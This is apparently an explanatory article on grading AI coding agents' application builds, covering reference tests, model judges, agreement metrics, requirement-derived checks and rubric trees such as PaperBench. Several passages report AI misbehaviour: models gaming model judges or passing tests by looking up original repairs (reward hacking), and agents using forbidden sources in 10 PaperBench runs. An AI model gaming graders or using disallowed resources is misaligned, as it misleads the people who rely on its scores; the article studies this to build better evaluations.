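# Grading application builds with rubrics, model judges and end-to-end tests

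## What is an application build, and why is it hard to grade?

An application build is a task in which an AI coding agent writes a complete program from a description, with no existing code to start from. A coding agent is a language model that can edit files, run commands and often operate a web browser, so it can write a program, try it out and repair it over many steps. Services such as Bolt.new and Lovable let people who do not program describe an application in ordinary language and leave the agent to decide how to make it. A grader is any procedure that checks a finished build and gives it a verdict or a score, whether a script, another model or a person with a checklist does the checking.

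Someone who asks a model to "build a booking site for a village hall" wants members to be able to sign in, see which slots are free and book one. The site must never give two members the hall at the same hour. A booking must still be there after the member reloads the page, so the site has to store it somewhere more lasting than the open browser tab. Each of these requirements is an acceptance criterion, a checkable statement of what the application must do. A volunteer could check them by hand in a few minutes, but it is hard to check them automatically for thousands of sites that all look different.

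### Bug fixes bring their own tests

Automatic grading of coding agents developed around bug fixes, which are much easier to grade than application builds. SWE-bench, a set of tasks from 2023, collects real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects, each with the pull request (the proposed code change) that resolved it. The survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) reports that SWE-bench includes only pull requests that also changed the project's tests, and that those tests were run to confirm that they fail before the fix and pass after it. The agent sees the bug report and the old code but not the tests. Its patch counts as correct if the failing tests now pass and the tests that already passed still do. Tests like these, written in advance and checked against a program known to be correct, are a reference test suite.

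This works because the agent's patch lands in the same project as the human's. The files and functions already have names, so a test written for the human repair can usually, but not always, call the agent's repair too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks from a cleaned-up version of SWE-bench that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. In 35.5% of them, the tests enforced details of the original repair that the task description did not require. For example, one repair added a helper function named `get_annotation`. The tests import it by name, so a correct solution that uses a different name crashes before the first test runs.

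That is a false failure, meaning that the grader rejects something that works. Since the auditors looked only at tasks that a strong model kept failing, the share in the whole set is presumably lower. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of tasks in the successor, SWE-Bench Pro, are also broken. Some of those have tests so thin that an incomplete fix passes, which is a false pass. According to the audit, the overly strict tests arise because developers write the tests in a pull request to validate one particular change, and don't intend them as a neutral standard for every possible solution.

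### Why the village hall has no such tests

Suppose an engineer builds the booking site herself and writes a test suite against it. Her first test clicks the button with the ID `book-slot` and then looks for a new row in the database table `bookings`. An agent's version lets members book by dragging across a calendar and stores the result in the table `reservations`. The first test fails because there is no such button, and every later test that depends on it fails too. The agent's site may refuse double bookings correctly, but the suite would fail before checking that.

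An ordinary user's request leaves the page structure, names, layout and database up to the builder. *EvoWeb* (Nukrai, Alon and colleagues, 2026) makes this a rule for its test requests, which specify the expected behaviour but never the files, components, class names or layout. Older web tasks often read like instructions to a developer and prescribe such details, which makes them easier to grade but less like what a real customer asks for.

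*Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026) uses a set of 100 application specifications, including one for an app to find and reserve parking. It avoids fixed selectors, the addresses by which a script locates an element on a page, and unit tests, which call a program's functions directly. Instead, a model uses a browser to go through each site and judges what a user would see. The benchmark still dictates the technology (the React framework for the pages, Supabase for the database), because applications built with free choice of tools were too varied to evaluate consistently at scale. So even a grader that looks only at behaviour on screen needs some agreement about how to start the application and where its data is stored.

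Grading would be much easier with a working original to compare against. *ProgramDistill* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) starts from 26 finished web applications, records 1,975 behaviours in them and replays these as checks on an agent's reconstruction. Nobody has a finished village hall site to record, but an agent might be able to write the missing tests from the description. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tried this in October 2026 with 165 open-source programs such as text processors and build tools. It gave agents a specification of each program, asked for a full test suite, and ran the suite against mutants, which are copies of the correct program in which one requirement no longer holds. The best agent, with Claude Opus 5, caught 55.5% of the mutants, while the programs that the same model wrote from the same specifications passed 91.8% of the reference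 tests. The correct program passed nearly all of that agent's tests. Agents' suites missed mutants mostly because they left out the combinations of inputs that would have exposed the fault.

The agents in that experiment worked from specifications with a median length of about 5,600 words, which the researchers had revised over several rounds to remove ambiguities. The village hall request is eight words long. It doesn't specify whether a member can cancel, whether the football club may take every Saturday until Christmas, or whether the caretaker needs to see who is coming, and the person who typed it may not have thought about these questions either. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, treats this as a basic property of the problem: people often cannot spell out what they expect until they see a program that gets it wrong, and such cases are hard to list in advance.

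Tran and colleagues require every tested feature to be stated in the specification or to follow clearly from it in the judgment of a qualified engineer. This rule leaves room for disagreement. One of their specifications describes a small social network whose feed sorts by "Newest" and "Trending", but it doesn't define trending. The matching test gives one like to the older of two posts and expects that post to rank first under "Trending". Most builders would pass, but one who counted only posts with several likes as trending would fail, and it isn't obvious that the builder would be at fault.

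### Comparing models and training them

People use grades of application builds for two purposes, and different grading errors matter for each. One purpose is to compare models. In March 2026, Tran and colleagues had 16 models build the same applications, and the best, GPT-5.3-Codex, passed 61.8% of the workflows (each a single user journey through an application). Such comparisons can show differences that bug-fixing tests hide. Claude Opus 4.6 and MiniMax M2.5 were 2.8 percentage points apart on SWE-bench but 42.7 points apart on these builds. Results also depend heavily on the standard for success. In *WebGameBench* (2026), agents built browser games, and the best configuration in May 2026 produced a usable game 76.9% of the time and an excellent one 20.2% of the time. A grader that is somewhat too harsh or too lenient can still give a useful comparison if it treats every model the same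 way. Random errors also shrink when averaged over many tasks. The damaging errors are those that affect some models more than others, such as when a grader has trouble operating a kind of menu that one model often builds.

The other purpose is training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task several times and a grader gives each attempt a score, called the reward. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal weights to make high-reward behaviour more likely and low-reward behaviour less likely, and this repeats over many tasks. Because the procedure uses only the reward to judge attempts, a false pass reinforces whatever behaviour produced the broken booking site, and a false failure makes good behaviour less likely.

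Developers can also use a grader to filter training data. They have a model produce many builds, keep those that score above a threshold, and train on them. *The Verification Horizon* points out that discarding some good builds does little harm when there are plenty of candidates, so the filter mainly needs to avoid false passes. When there are few candidates, it also has to avoid false failures. Reinforcement learning needs a grader that ranks the attempts correctly and leaves enough distance between their scores. If a strict grader gives every village hall site two out of ten, the model learns almost nothing, even if each score is right.

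### Three demands on a grader

*The Verification Horizon*, which dates from June 2026, sets out three demands on any grader that serves as a reward. It must be scalable, meaning cheap enough to run as often as training requires. It must be faithful, so that the score reflects what the user actually wanted and not some narrow stand-in. And it must be robust: its verdicts have to hold up across varied and hostile inputs, and go on holding up while a model under training gets better at finding its weak spots. (Raising the score without doing the task better is reward hacking.)

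The Qwen team's claim is that the usual graders each manage two of these:

- Tests are cheap and relatively robust, but they cover only a thin layer of what the user wants. A test can establish that a second booking for Saturday at ten gets an error. It has little to contribute on whether the calendar makes sense to a seventy-year-old.
- Model judges, language models that score a build from material such as its code or screenshots, are cheap and can take in the whole request. A model in training can learn what impresses them.
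- Human experts understand the request and are hard to fool, but no developer can hire enough of them to score every attempt in a training run.

This sorting is useful but coarse, and some of the same paper's examples strain it. The paper describes models that passed tests by looking up the original repair, so even "relatively robust" tests can be gamed. It also concedes that a judge with only source code and fixed screenshots has trouble verifying form validation and other runtime behavior. On the village hall site, that includes double booking and the reload, the two criteria that matter most. How faithful a model judge can be depends heavily on what it can see, and much of the recent work on graders gives it more to see.

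### Measuring how good a grader is

To test a grader, researchers compare its verdicts with a reference, usually the verdicts of people who used the same builds. The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of items on which the grader and the reference give the same verdict. Precision is the share of the grader's passes that deserved to pass, so false passes lower it. Recall is the share of items deserving a pass that the grader passed, so false failures lower it. Some papers compute precision and recall for failures instead of passes, so the terms can mean different things in different papers.

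Agreement rates can flatter badly. Imagine 1,000 checks on village hall sites, of which 900 truly pass and 100 truly fail. A grader that passes everything without looking agrees with the truth 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would bring:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement rate, and $p_e$ is the rate to expect if both sides handed out verdicts at random, each keeping its own proportion of passes and failures. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. For the lazy grader, $p_e = 0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.9$, exactly its observed agreement, so kappa is zero. Compare it with a grader that catches 70 of the 100 real failures and wrongly fails 30 of the 900 good items:

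| | Passes everything | Catches 70 failures, wrongly fails 30 good items |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 90% | 94% |
| Precision | 90% | 96.7% |
| Recall | 100% | 96.7% |
| Real failures caught | 0% | 70% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.67 |

The decent grader agrees with the truth only four percentage points more often than the useless one. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) suggests interpreting kappa through the disagreements. The decent grader's kappa of 0.67 means that it disagrees with the truth on 6% of items, a third of the 18% expected by chance.

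The same agreement rate can also go with very different kappas. In a worked example from Vanbelle and colleagues, two obstetricians classify 20 fetal heart traces as normal or abnormal and agree on 17, which is 85%, with a kappa of 0.69. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared 21 model judges with human raters on a standard set of chatbot answers, and there 85% agreement went with a kappa of only about 0.48. (Their agreement rate leaves out the comparisons that the human rater called a tie, so some of that gap may come from the bookkeeping.)

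A weakness of kappa is that it depends on how common failures are. If the second grader in the table had the same skill but graded a batch with only 20 real failures in 1,000, its kappa would drop from 0.67 to about 0.40. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) makes this objection and also argues that correcting for chance is irrelevant when the truth is known. It recommends averaging the share of good items that pass and the share of bad items that fail. By this measure, the second grader scores 83% in both batches and the lazy one scores 50%. For application builds, the reference is normally another person's opinion rather than a known truth, so kappa remains in common use.

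These measures all apply to pass-or-fail verdicts. For scores, the usual tool is rank correlation, which compares the order in which two graders place the same items and runs from -1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (identical). Kendall's tau is an average over all pairs of items, where a pair counts as +1 if both graders put it in the same order, -1 if they put it in opposite orders, and 0 if either has a tie. Spearman's rho correlates the items' positions in the two rankings, so an item that is several positions off lowers rho more than an item that is off by one. If people rank four booking sites A, B, C, D and a grader ranks them B, A, C, D, five of the six pairs match, so tau is (5 - 1)/6, or 0.67, and rho is 0.8.

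Neither coefficient reflects how high the scores are. A grader that adds 20 points to every site's correct score still gets a perfect 1. That is harmless on a leaderboard, but it is a serious problem if any site scoring above 80 counts as ready to publish. A high coefficient is also far easier to get when ranking eight models by their average over hundreds of tasks than when ranking four sites built for one request, because averaging smooths over mistakes about single builds. A grader can rank builds better than another and still be slightly worse at filtering them. In *The Verification Horizon*, Qwen 3.7 Plus ordered builds better than DeepSeek V4 Pro (a tau of 0.55 against 0.42), but in the same test the builds that DeepSeek let through a fixed threshold were slightly better on average.

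## How is a plain-language request turned into checks?

Measuring a grader means counting its right and wrong verdicts on a list of checks, and for an application build someone has to write that list first. Even a grader that carries out every check perfectly will approve a village hall booking site that allows double bookings if no check has two people try to book the same slot.

### From the request to the test steps

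The request "build a booking site for a village hall" mentions no users or actions, so the first step is to supply them, such as a member booking a free slot. Each action leads to one or more acceptance criteria, and the wording of a criterion, for example one about double-booking, determines which sites will pass.

A loose criterion would be "The site handles booking conflicts properly." A site might warn the second member about the clash but still save both bookings. A lenient grader could count the warning as proper handling, even though two parties would arrive for the same slot on Saturday at ten.

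A criterion can also be too strict, such as "When a second member clicks Book on a taken slot, a red message appears." Many good sites grey out taken slots, so members can't click them and no message is needed. These sites would fail the criterion even though they prevent double-booking.

A better version is "Once a member has a booking, no other member can obtain one that overlaps it, and the original booking stays as it was." This specifies the outcome and leaves the method to the builder. The word "overlaps" makes the check fail a site that compares only starting times, which would refuse a second booking at 10:00 but accept one at 10:30. The last clause makes the check fail a site that resolves the clash by overwriting the first booking.

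To become a test, the criterion needs actions and an expected outcome for each:

| Action | Expected outcome |
|---|---|
| Sign up as a new member, Anna, and book the hall for next Saturday from 10:00 to 12:00 | Anna can see her booking |
| Reload the page | The booking is still there |
| Sign out, sign up as Ben, and try every route the site offers to book a time that overlaps Anna's | Ben ends up with no overlapping booking |
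| Sign in as Anna again | Her booking has not changed |

The test creates its own members and bookings, so it doesn't depend on the builder's sample data. It doesn't check whether Ben's calendar shows Anna's slot as taken, because a separate criterion covers whether members can see which slots are free. A site that shows every slot and refuses Ben only when he confirms has still prevented the double-booking.

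### Model drafts, product managers and an audit

Tran and colleagues did this for 100 applications, taking ideas from consumer apps, startup proposals, consulting case studies and common needs inside companies. Of the 100, 24 are for personal use, 45 are for someone starting a business and 31 are internal company tools. GPT-5 drafted each specification along with 6 to 23 workflows. Two product managers then edited every task and marked each test as accept, modify or reject.

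Before finalizing the workflows, the product managers checked each one line by line to confirm that the specification covered everything it tested. A language model then searched for remaining mismatches, steps that were impossible in a browser, and workflows that interfered with one another. People corrected whatever it found. The final set had 964 workflows with 10,131 substeps, or about ten substeps each.

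The substeps are in plain language. Krishnan (2025) recalls in *Behind the Scenes of Vibe Code Bench* that the team first wanted conventional unit tests, but decided against them because they would have required a fixed code structure, which is less realistic. Instead, a browser agent, a model that operates the page by itself, works out which button a step refers to.

Tests may check only features that the specification states or clearly implies, which guards against the kind of false failure that OpenAI's audit found in bug-fixing tasks. Krishnan's aim is that independent developers should be able to build an application that passes all the tests. For the same reason, any email address, username or form value that a test uses must appear in the specification or be something the tester can choose.

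Some overly strict steps got through anyway. The specification for a small social network limits posts to 280 characters. One of its workflows tries to publish 281 characters and requires an in-app message that the text is too long. A text box that stops accepting characters at 280 enforces the limit just as well but never produces the message. Another workflow requires a confirmation message after a member edits a profile, though the specification doesn't mention one. Both workflows have six substeps and pass only if at least 90% succeed, so failing one substep fails the workflow.

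The checks can also miss faults. The specification lets members edit and delete only their own posts, and one workflow is meant to verify this, but all eight of its steps use a single account. None of the application's ten workflows has a member try to edit or delete someone else's post, so a site that let any member delete any post could pass them all. The specification also requires every key workflow to fit into one browser session, which keeps the tests simple but means that two members never act at the same moment. A booking site may correctly refuse Ben five minutes after Anna books, but still accept both if they press the button in the same second.

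The rule leaves out anything the specification's writers did not think of and an engineer would not clearly infer, so it works best with fairly complete specifications. Krishnan describes these specifications as longer than what people usually type into an app-building service, though much shorter than a professional requirements document. A good score therefore shows that a model can build from a clear brief, but it is weaker evidence of how the model would handle the eight-word village hall request.

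### Deriving expected states from requirements

Two rounds of human editing for every application are slow, so several groups have tried to automate more of the work. *WebRISE*, a benchmark published in June 2026 by researchers at Tsinghua University, Huawei and other institutions, derives its checks from lists of requirements rather than from a reference program. Its 442 tasks ask for self-contained web pages that run without a server.

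Industry practitioners supplied the material for the tasks, and the researchers turned it into 2,276 explicit requirements and 2,995 implicit ones. Explicit requirements are functions the user asked for, such as filtering a list. Implicit requirements are behaviour the product needs but the user never mentioned, such as going back to page one of the results when the filter changes.

Prompted models then do the derivation in stages. The village hall can serve as an illustration:

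1. From the requirements, a model writes a starting-condition contract, a short description of what the page must be ready to do when it opens. For the hall this might be "The page opens on a calendar with at least one free slot." The contract sets no layout and no exact number of items. Builders see it, so the prompt tells the model to remove any wording that gives away an implicit requirement.
2. A model writes test items, each with a user's intention and the result to expect. An item might be "book a free slot", with the result that the slot no longer counts as free. Every requirement must appear in at least one item, and items must not name particular buttons or invent behaviour that no requirement supports.
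3. A model arranges the items into a graph of states and transitions. Booking leads from the state "slot free" to the state "slot taken". An attempt to book the taken slot leads from "slot taken" back to the same state, because nothing lasting should change.

With the graph, a grader can test both what an action should change and what it should leave alone. The researchers generated one page from each full list of requirements and kept the task only if the checks ran reliably on that page. This removes contradictory or impossible checks, but it can't show that a good page with a different design would pass.

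Human annotators judged whether each derived transition matched its requirement in 300 sampled cases. The derivation agreed with the majority of annotators 86% of the time (kappa 0.78), and two human annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time (kappa 0.81). So the models translated a given requirement into a check about as consistently as a person did. The study did not test whether the list of requirements was missing anything important.

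The researchers also planted 25 faults in working pages. The graph-based checks caught 16. Checks in the style of WebGen-Bench, an earlier benchmark that mostly compares single actions with expected results, caught 8 if doubtful verdicts counted as detections and 1 if only clear failures did. Only the graph-based checks caught a fault where editing a saved link worked but silently corrupted the other saved links, and another where a poll confirmed a vote without raising the count. The comparison somewhat favours the graph, because all the planted faults involve lost or inconsistent state, which the graph was built to find.

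### Inferring what each step should leave behind

*WebTestPilot* (Teoh, Lin and colleagues, 2026) takes a written test requirement, which can be informal, and splits it into steps, each with a condition that must hold beforehand, an action and an expectation. Before the tool checks a step, a language model infers from the requirement and the pages visited so far what else should be true.

In their shopping cart example, the written expectation after clicking "Add to Cart" is only that the product is now in the cart. From the earlier pages, the tool infers that the previous items must still be there, that the new product's title, price and quantity must match what the shopper chose, and that the subtotal must have risen by exactly the product's price. On the village hall site, the same reasoning would add to "Anna's booking appears" a check that her earlier bookings remain.

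The model writes these expectations as short pieces of code, which the computer runs on values read from the page. This avoids relying on models' direct answers, which vary. When the researchers showed five models the same screenshot ten times each and asked whether the cart held only one item, they got seven distinct answers.

For the main test, they wrote 100 requirements for four established open-source applications, including an online shop and an invoicing program, and planted one bug for each requirement. In February 2026, the tool's precision and recall at detecting these bugs were both 96%. PinATA, the strongest earlier tool that could detect bugs, reached 26% precision and 69% recall. Of 23 bugs recreated from the projects' public issue lists, the new tool found 22 and PinATA found 15.

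These figures are high, but the requirements were also unusually good. The researchers based them on the applications' user documentation, with actions and expected outcomes in order, and Teoh and colleagues list the assumption of complete requirements as a limitation. When they randomly deleted 10% of the sentences, the share of tests that the tool could complete with GPT-4.1 fell from 100% to 70%. It fell just as far when they summarised the requirements or rewrote them in another style, so part of the difficulty lies in reading the text. The tool can infer what else should follow from a written step, but if the requirement never mentions Ben, it has no instruction to try Anna's slot as a second member.

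### Writing the checklist and finding the defects

Thinking of Ben in the first place is a separate skill, and Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *WebTestBench*, measure it separately. Their benchmark, from March 2026, contains 100 applications that they generated with Lovable from instructions of roughly a hundred words. Human annotators wrote a checklist for each application, 1,750 items in all, and recorded whether the application passed each one. It failed 448 of them. (The annotators kept changing the applications until each had at least three defects, so this is no guide to how often Lovable's output fails.)

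A model under test reads the instruction and writes its own checklist, then operates the application in a browser and marks each item as pass or fail. Coverage is the share of items in the human checklist that the model's checklist also contains, with another model matching items by meaning. The second score, F1, combines precision and recall on real defects and is low if either is low. A defect that the checklist missed counts as undetected.

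No model covered more than 66% of the human items, and GPT-5.1 had the best F1, at 26.4%. Coverage was between 76% and 83% for ordinary functions, such as submitting a search, but only between 40% and 54% for constraints, which include rules against invalid or conflicting actions. The benchmark's example of a constraint is that two users must not be able to reserve the same meeting room for overlapping times.

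The researchers then gave some models the human checklist and asked them only to find the defects. F1 rose from 21.9% to 49.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 26.4% to 46.8% for GPT-5.1. Constraints were now the easiest kind of item, with an F1 of 66.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. If a site accepts a double booking, the error is visible, so it is comparatively easy to catch once the check is on the list.

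The coverage figures probably understate how well models do this. The prompt allows only necessary items, and at most 20 of them, while the human lists average 17.5. In a sample of 20 applications, three models averaged between 18 and 20 items, close to the limit. The annotators also adjusted their lists after using the finished application, which the models had not seen. A sensible check that the annotators didn't think of earns no credit. However, the prompt helps the models in one way, because one of its example constraints is that nobody can book an occupied meeting room.

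The models date from early 2026 or before. Newer ones may well do better, although the agents that wrote test suites for Egashira and colleagues in October 2026 still had a similar weakness.

### Who decides that double-booking is wrong?

The village hall request doesn't mention preventing double-booking. Under the rule that Tran and colleagues use, a test could probably check for it anyway, because a booking that somebody else can also have is hardly a booking. In Kong and colleagues' benchmark, annotators decide which unstated requirements to check. They are instructed to go beyond what the request mentions and think of likely corner cases, and a senior annotator settles disagreements.

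Many unstated requirements are less obvious, such as how late a member may cancel or how many Saturdays one club may take. People who run village halls would answer these questions differently, so a check that enforces one answer mostly measures whether the builder shares the checklist author's habits. *WebRISE* acknowledges a version of this problem, because its contributors come mainly from one region and that region's product conventions shape what its checks count as expected.

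One rule in its prompt for writing test items is that an implicit requirement may refine a behaviour the user asked for but may not introduce a new scenario. Refusing Ben's overlapping booking refines the behaviour "members can book the hall". A cap on Saturdays per club would be a new scenario, so a grader that follows the rule would leave it out. The rule is workable, but the distinction will not always be this clear. People could disagree, for example, about whether a confirmation email refines booking or is a separate feature.

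Leaving out implicit requirements would avoid these arguments but hide many failures. *WebRISE* found that 14 models building pages from text descriptions met, on average, 56.4% of explicit requirements and 43.0% of implicit ones. For the best model, GPT-5.5, the figures were 71.1% and 55.3%. When the models also received a video of the page in use, the average gap shrank from 13.5 points to 7.7, presumably because the video shows some of the behaviour that the text leaves out. Reporting the two rates separately is a sensible compromise, because readers who think unstated requirements are unfair can look at the explicit score alone.

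### Letting the builder ask

A human developer who received the village hall request would phone to ask about cancellations. *ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) is a benchmark built around the possibility of asking such questions. A vague request written from scratch would have no right answer to grade against, so the researchers start with precise requirements and remove detail. Each of the 480 tasks, which cover 12 programming languages, begins with an open-source project that passes its own tests. The researchers use the project's behaviour to produce a detailed requirements document and a set of checks that compare inputs with outputs, whatever language the new program uses.

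They then hide part of the document, at three levels of vagueness. At the vaguest level, the agent receives a short request like one from a product manager, without selected details of interfaces, edge cases and architecture. The middle level restores some of these details, and the mildest omits only a few. The checks are the same at every level, so a drop in the score reflects the missing information.

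The agent can ask a limited number of questions of a simulated user, a program that answers only from records of the hidden requirements and so can't invent new ones or leak the original code. For example, records drawn from a finished village hall site might include a rule that members can cancel until the evening before. An agent that asked how late a member may cancel would get that answer, while one that guessed would risk failing the check. The original program settles whatever the request leaves open, so nobody has to argue about what an engineer would infer.

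Peng and colleagues ran tests with six models and two agent frameworks and found that asking questions recovered only part of what the agents lost by not having the full document. Agents that uncovered more of the hidden requirements did not necessarily pass more checks. The researchers place the main difficulty after the conversation, when agents have to retain the answers and build them into a coherent program.

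The simulated user has an easier job than a real one because every hidden detail has a recorded answer. A real user, such as the person who wants the village hall site, may have no view on cancellations until somebody cancels. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) comes a little closer to that situation with coding sessions in which the requirements emerge over several turns, so the agent has to revise its work as it learns what the user wants.

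## How are many requirements combined into one score?

A finished checklist gives a pass or fail for each requirement. To rank two builds or reward one of them, a grader has to combine these results into a single score, and the rule for combining them can affect the outcome as much as the checks themselves.

### Scoring a rubric tree

A rubric is a written list of criteria, often weighted, against which a grader scores a build. A rubric tree arranges the criteria in levels. At the bottom are the leaves, each a yes-or-no check that scores 1 or 0. Everything above the leaves is a parent, and a parent's score is the weighted mean of its children's scores:

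$$S(v) = \frac{\sum_{c} w_c \, S(c)}{\sum_{c} w_c}$$

Here $v$ is the parent, $c$ runs over its children, and $w_c$ is the weight of child $c$. The grader works up the tree to the root, whose score is the score of the whole build.

Suppose the rubric for the village hall site gives booking 50% of the total, accounts 30% and appearance 20%. Booking has three leaves: creating a booking (40% of that branch), refusing an overlapping one (40%) and keeping a booking after a reload (20%). Accounts has two equal leaves and appearance has one. Each leaf's share of the final score is the product of the weights along its path, so refusing an overlapping booking is worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20.

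If a site does everything right except refuse overlaps, its booking branch scores 0.6 and the site scores 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.80. A flat count of the six leaves gives 5/6, or 0.83. An all-or-nothing rule gives 0. Two other faulty sites make the differences clearer:

| Fault | Rubric tree | Flat count | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts overlapping bookings | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Works perfectly but looks terrible | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0 |
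| The Book button does nothing | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0 |

The last site scores so high because nobody, including Ben, can book anything, so it passes a check that only tests for an overlapping booking.

The hall's secretary would probably not agree with any one column for every site. If she is deciding whether to publish the site that accepts overlapping bookings, 0 is about right, because her paper diary never double-booked the hall. If she is deciding whether to keep that site and ask for one more repair, 0.80 is fair. For the ugly site, 0 is absurd. All three rules give the ugly site and the double-booking site the same score, and she would not accept that they are equally good.

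Better weights can't fully solve this. In a weighted mean, a site that fails only one leaf, with share $w$, still scores $1 - w$. To push an otherwise correct site that allows double-booking below 0.5, the overlap check would need more than half the total weight, leaving less than half for everything else. Weighting can make a requirement count more than others but can't make it indispensable.

The tree has one clear advantage over the flat count, which is that a branch keeps its weight however many leaves it has. If the author splits appearance into ten checks on fonts, spacing and colours, the flat score of the double-booking site rises to 14/15, or 0.93, although the site is the same. The tree still gives 0.80 because appearance still counts for 20%.

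### PaperBench

The best-known rubric trees grade research code. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), published by OpenAI, asks agents to replicate 20 papers from ICML 2024, a leading machine learning conference. The agent receives the paper and some clarifications from its authors, and must write all the code for the experiments from scratch. It may not look at the authors' code and never sees the rubric. Its submission must include a script that runs everything. The researchers run this script on a fresh machine to tell real results from numbers the agent typed in.

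Two research engineers drafted each tree, colleagues reviewed it, and one of the paper's original authors then corrected it. They kept splitting requirements until an expert who knew the paper could check each leaf in under 15 minutes. Each tree took many tens of hours to build. The 20 trees have 8,316 leaves in total, ranging from 69 to 1,963 per tree. The writers set the weights by hand, based on how important each requirement is relative to its siblings, not how hard it is to meet.

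There are three types of leaf:

- Code development leaves (3,674) check whether the source code appears to implement something correctly.
- Execution leaves (4,076) check whether running the script actually carried out a given step.
- Result match leaves (566) check whether the outcome agrees with a finding in the paper.

In principle the result leaves would be enough, since replication means matching the results. Starace and colleagues added the other types so that scores would rise gradually as agents improve. They also needed a tree because the leaf counts are uneven. In the largest rubric, 1,815 of the 1,963 leaves are execution leaves, and a flat count over the whole benchmark would give that one paper 24% of the total. Scoring each paper separately gives it 5%.

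A model judge grades one leaf at a time. It receives the paper, the clarifications, some preceding criteria for context and the relevant files. If the submission is too long, the model first ranks the files by relevance and reads only the top ten. For a result leaf, it reads the files the run produced, not the source code. It describes what a correct solution should look like, compares that with what it finds, and scores the leaf 0 or 1.

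To test the judge, people graded replication attempts for five papers leaf by leaf. With the model o3-mini, the judge reached an F1 of 0.83 against the human grades, compared with 0.49 for random guessing. It did best on result leaves (0.94), then execution leaves (0.82), and worst on code leaves (0.72), because it is hard to tell that code is correct just by reading it. Grading one submission cost about $66, compared with an estimated $1,200 for a human expert. The larger model o1 scored only slightly higher, at 0.84, and cost $830.

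The weak result on code leaves matters because agents earned most of their points there. In April 2025 the best model in the main test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 21.0%. It scored 35.4% on code leaves, 1.8% on execution leaves and 0.7% on result leaves. In a modified setup that stopped agents from quitting early, o1 averaged 24.4% with 0.0% on result leaves. So an agent could get about a quarter of the marks without reproducing any of a paper's findings.

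Machine learning PhDs showed a milder version of the same pattern. On a subset of three papers, the best of three attempts scored 41.4% after 48 hours, with 72.4% on code leaves and 8.9% on result leaves.

Starace and colleagues also tried two cheaper ways of grading. PaperBench Code-Dev skips running the submission and grades only the code leaves, for about $10 a paper. For o1, its scores correlated only weakly with those on the full benchmark (0.48), and it relies entirely on the leaves that the judge grades least accurately. It is still used, for example in *ReproAgent* (2026) to test a system that turns papers into code. The second method cuts the tree off at a certain depth and has the judge give each remaining subtree a score between 0 and 1. Cutting at the third level reduced the cost tenfold and barely changed the score of the submission they examined, though they also saw cases where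 it worked badly.

### Scores and successors in 2026

PaperBench scores have since risen sharply. In August 2026 Qwen published a comparison in which its own Qwen3.8-Max scored 93.0, GPT-5.6 Sol 90.5 and Fable 5 88.8. Some of the rise may come from memorization, because the original authors' code for almost all of the papers is online, and Starace and colleagues warned that future models might have learned it in training.

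Scores also depend on the software around the model. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested somewhat older models on three of the papers, where the better runs scored around 0.6. With the same rubrics, GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 when the agent framework condensed its working history after 160,000 tokens instead of 260,000 or more.

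A harder successor covers antennas, photonics, chemistry, biology and robotics. Wu, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *PaperBenchX*, wrote 93 tasks with 3,168 leaves, each task built around one claim in a published paper. The agent has to support the claim by running specialised scientific software. Their formula is the rubric tree with the levels multiplied out:

$$R = \sum_i w_i s_i, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

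where $w_i$ is a leaf's share of the whole and $s_i$ its score. Unlike in PaperBench, $s_i$ can be any value from 0 to 1. They report the average of $R$ as the partial score, and the share of tasks where $R$ exceeds 0.9 as the full rate. In October 2026 GPT-6 Astra led with a partial score of 59.1% and a full rate of 14.0%, which is 13 tasks out of 93. No model fully reproduced 71 of the tasks.

Three models appear in both sets of published results:

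| Model | PaperBench, August 2026 | PaperBenchX partial score, October 2026 | PaperBenchX full rate, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 93.0 | 46.8 | 5.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.5 | 55.1 | 9.7 |
| Fable 5 | 88.8 | 58.0 | 11.8 |

The order is reversed, but three models and two different test setups are too little evidence to conclude much from that. The last two columns give a more useful comparison, since agents earned about half of the rubric credit but seldom finished. On average they scored 63% on building the scientific model, 62% on running it and 43% on the leaves that test whether the output supports the claim. GPT-6 Astra scored 43.5% on a task to reproduce an eight-element smartphone antenna. It earned credit for several secondary measurements but missed the paper's central signal-matching target.

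Other researchers have questioned whether a rubric score is the right measure. *NatureBench* (2026) tests whether the agent can match or beat the best result reported in the source paper, instead of grading replication with a rubric. *SA-Bench* (2026) criticizes PaperBench and similar benchmarks for not classifying how an agent's code departs from the paper. A rubric tree can show which branch failed, but not whether the agent misread the method, simplified it or invented something.

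### Gates and thresholds

Many graders make a requirement mandatory by adding a gate, a check that removes part or all of the score if it fails. The most common gate gives a build zero if the application does not start. This matters mainly when a build can earn points from its code alone, because a site that does not start already fails nearly every check that uses the running site. In PaperBench, a submission without the required script gets 0 on every execution and result leaf of the rubric but keeps its points for code. PaperBench also gives a total score of zero for cheating. Starace and colleagues applied this rule to 10 of 646 runs in which the agent had used forbidden sources.

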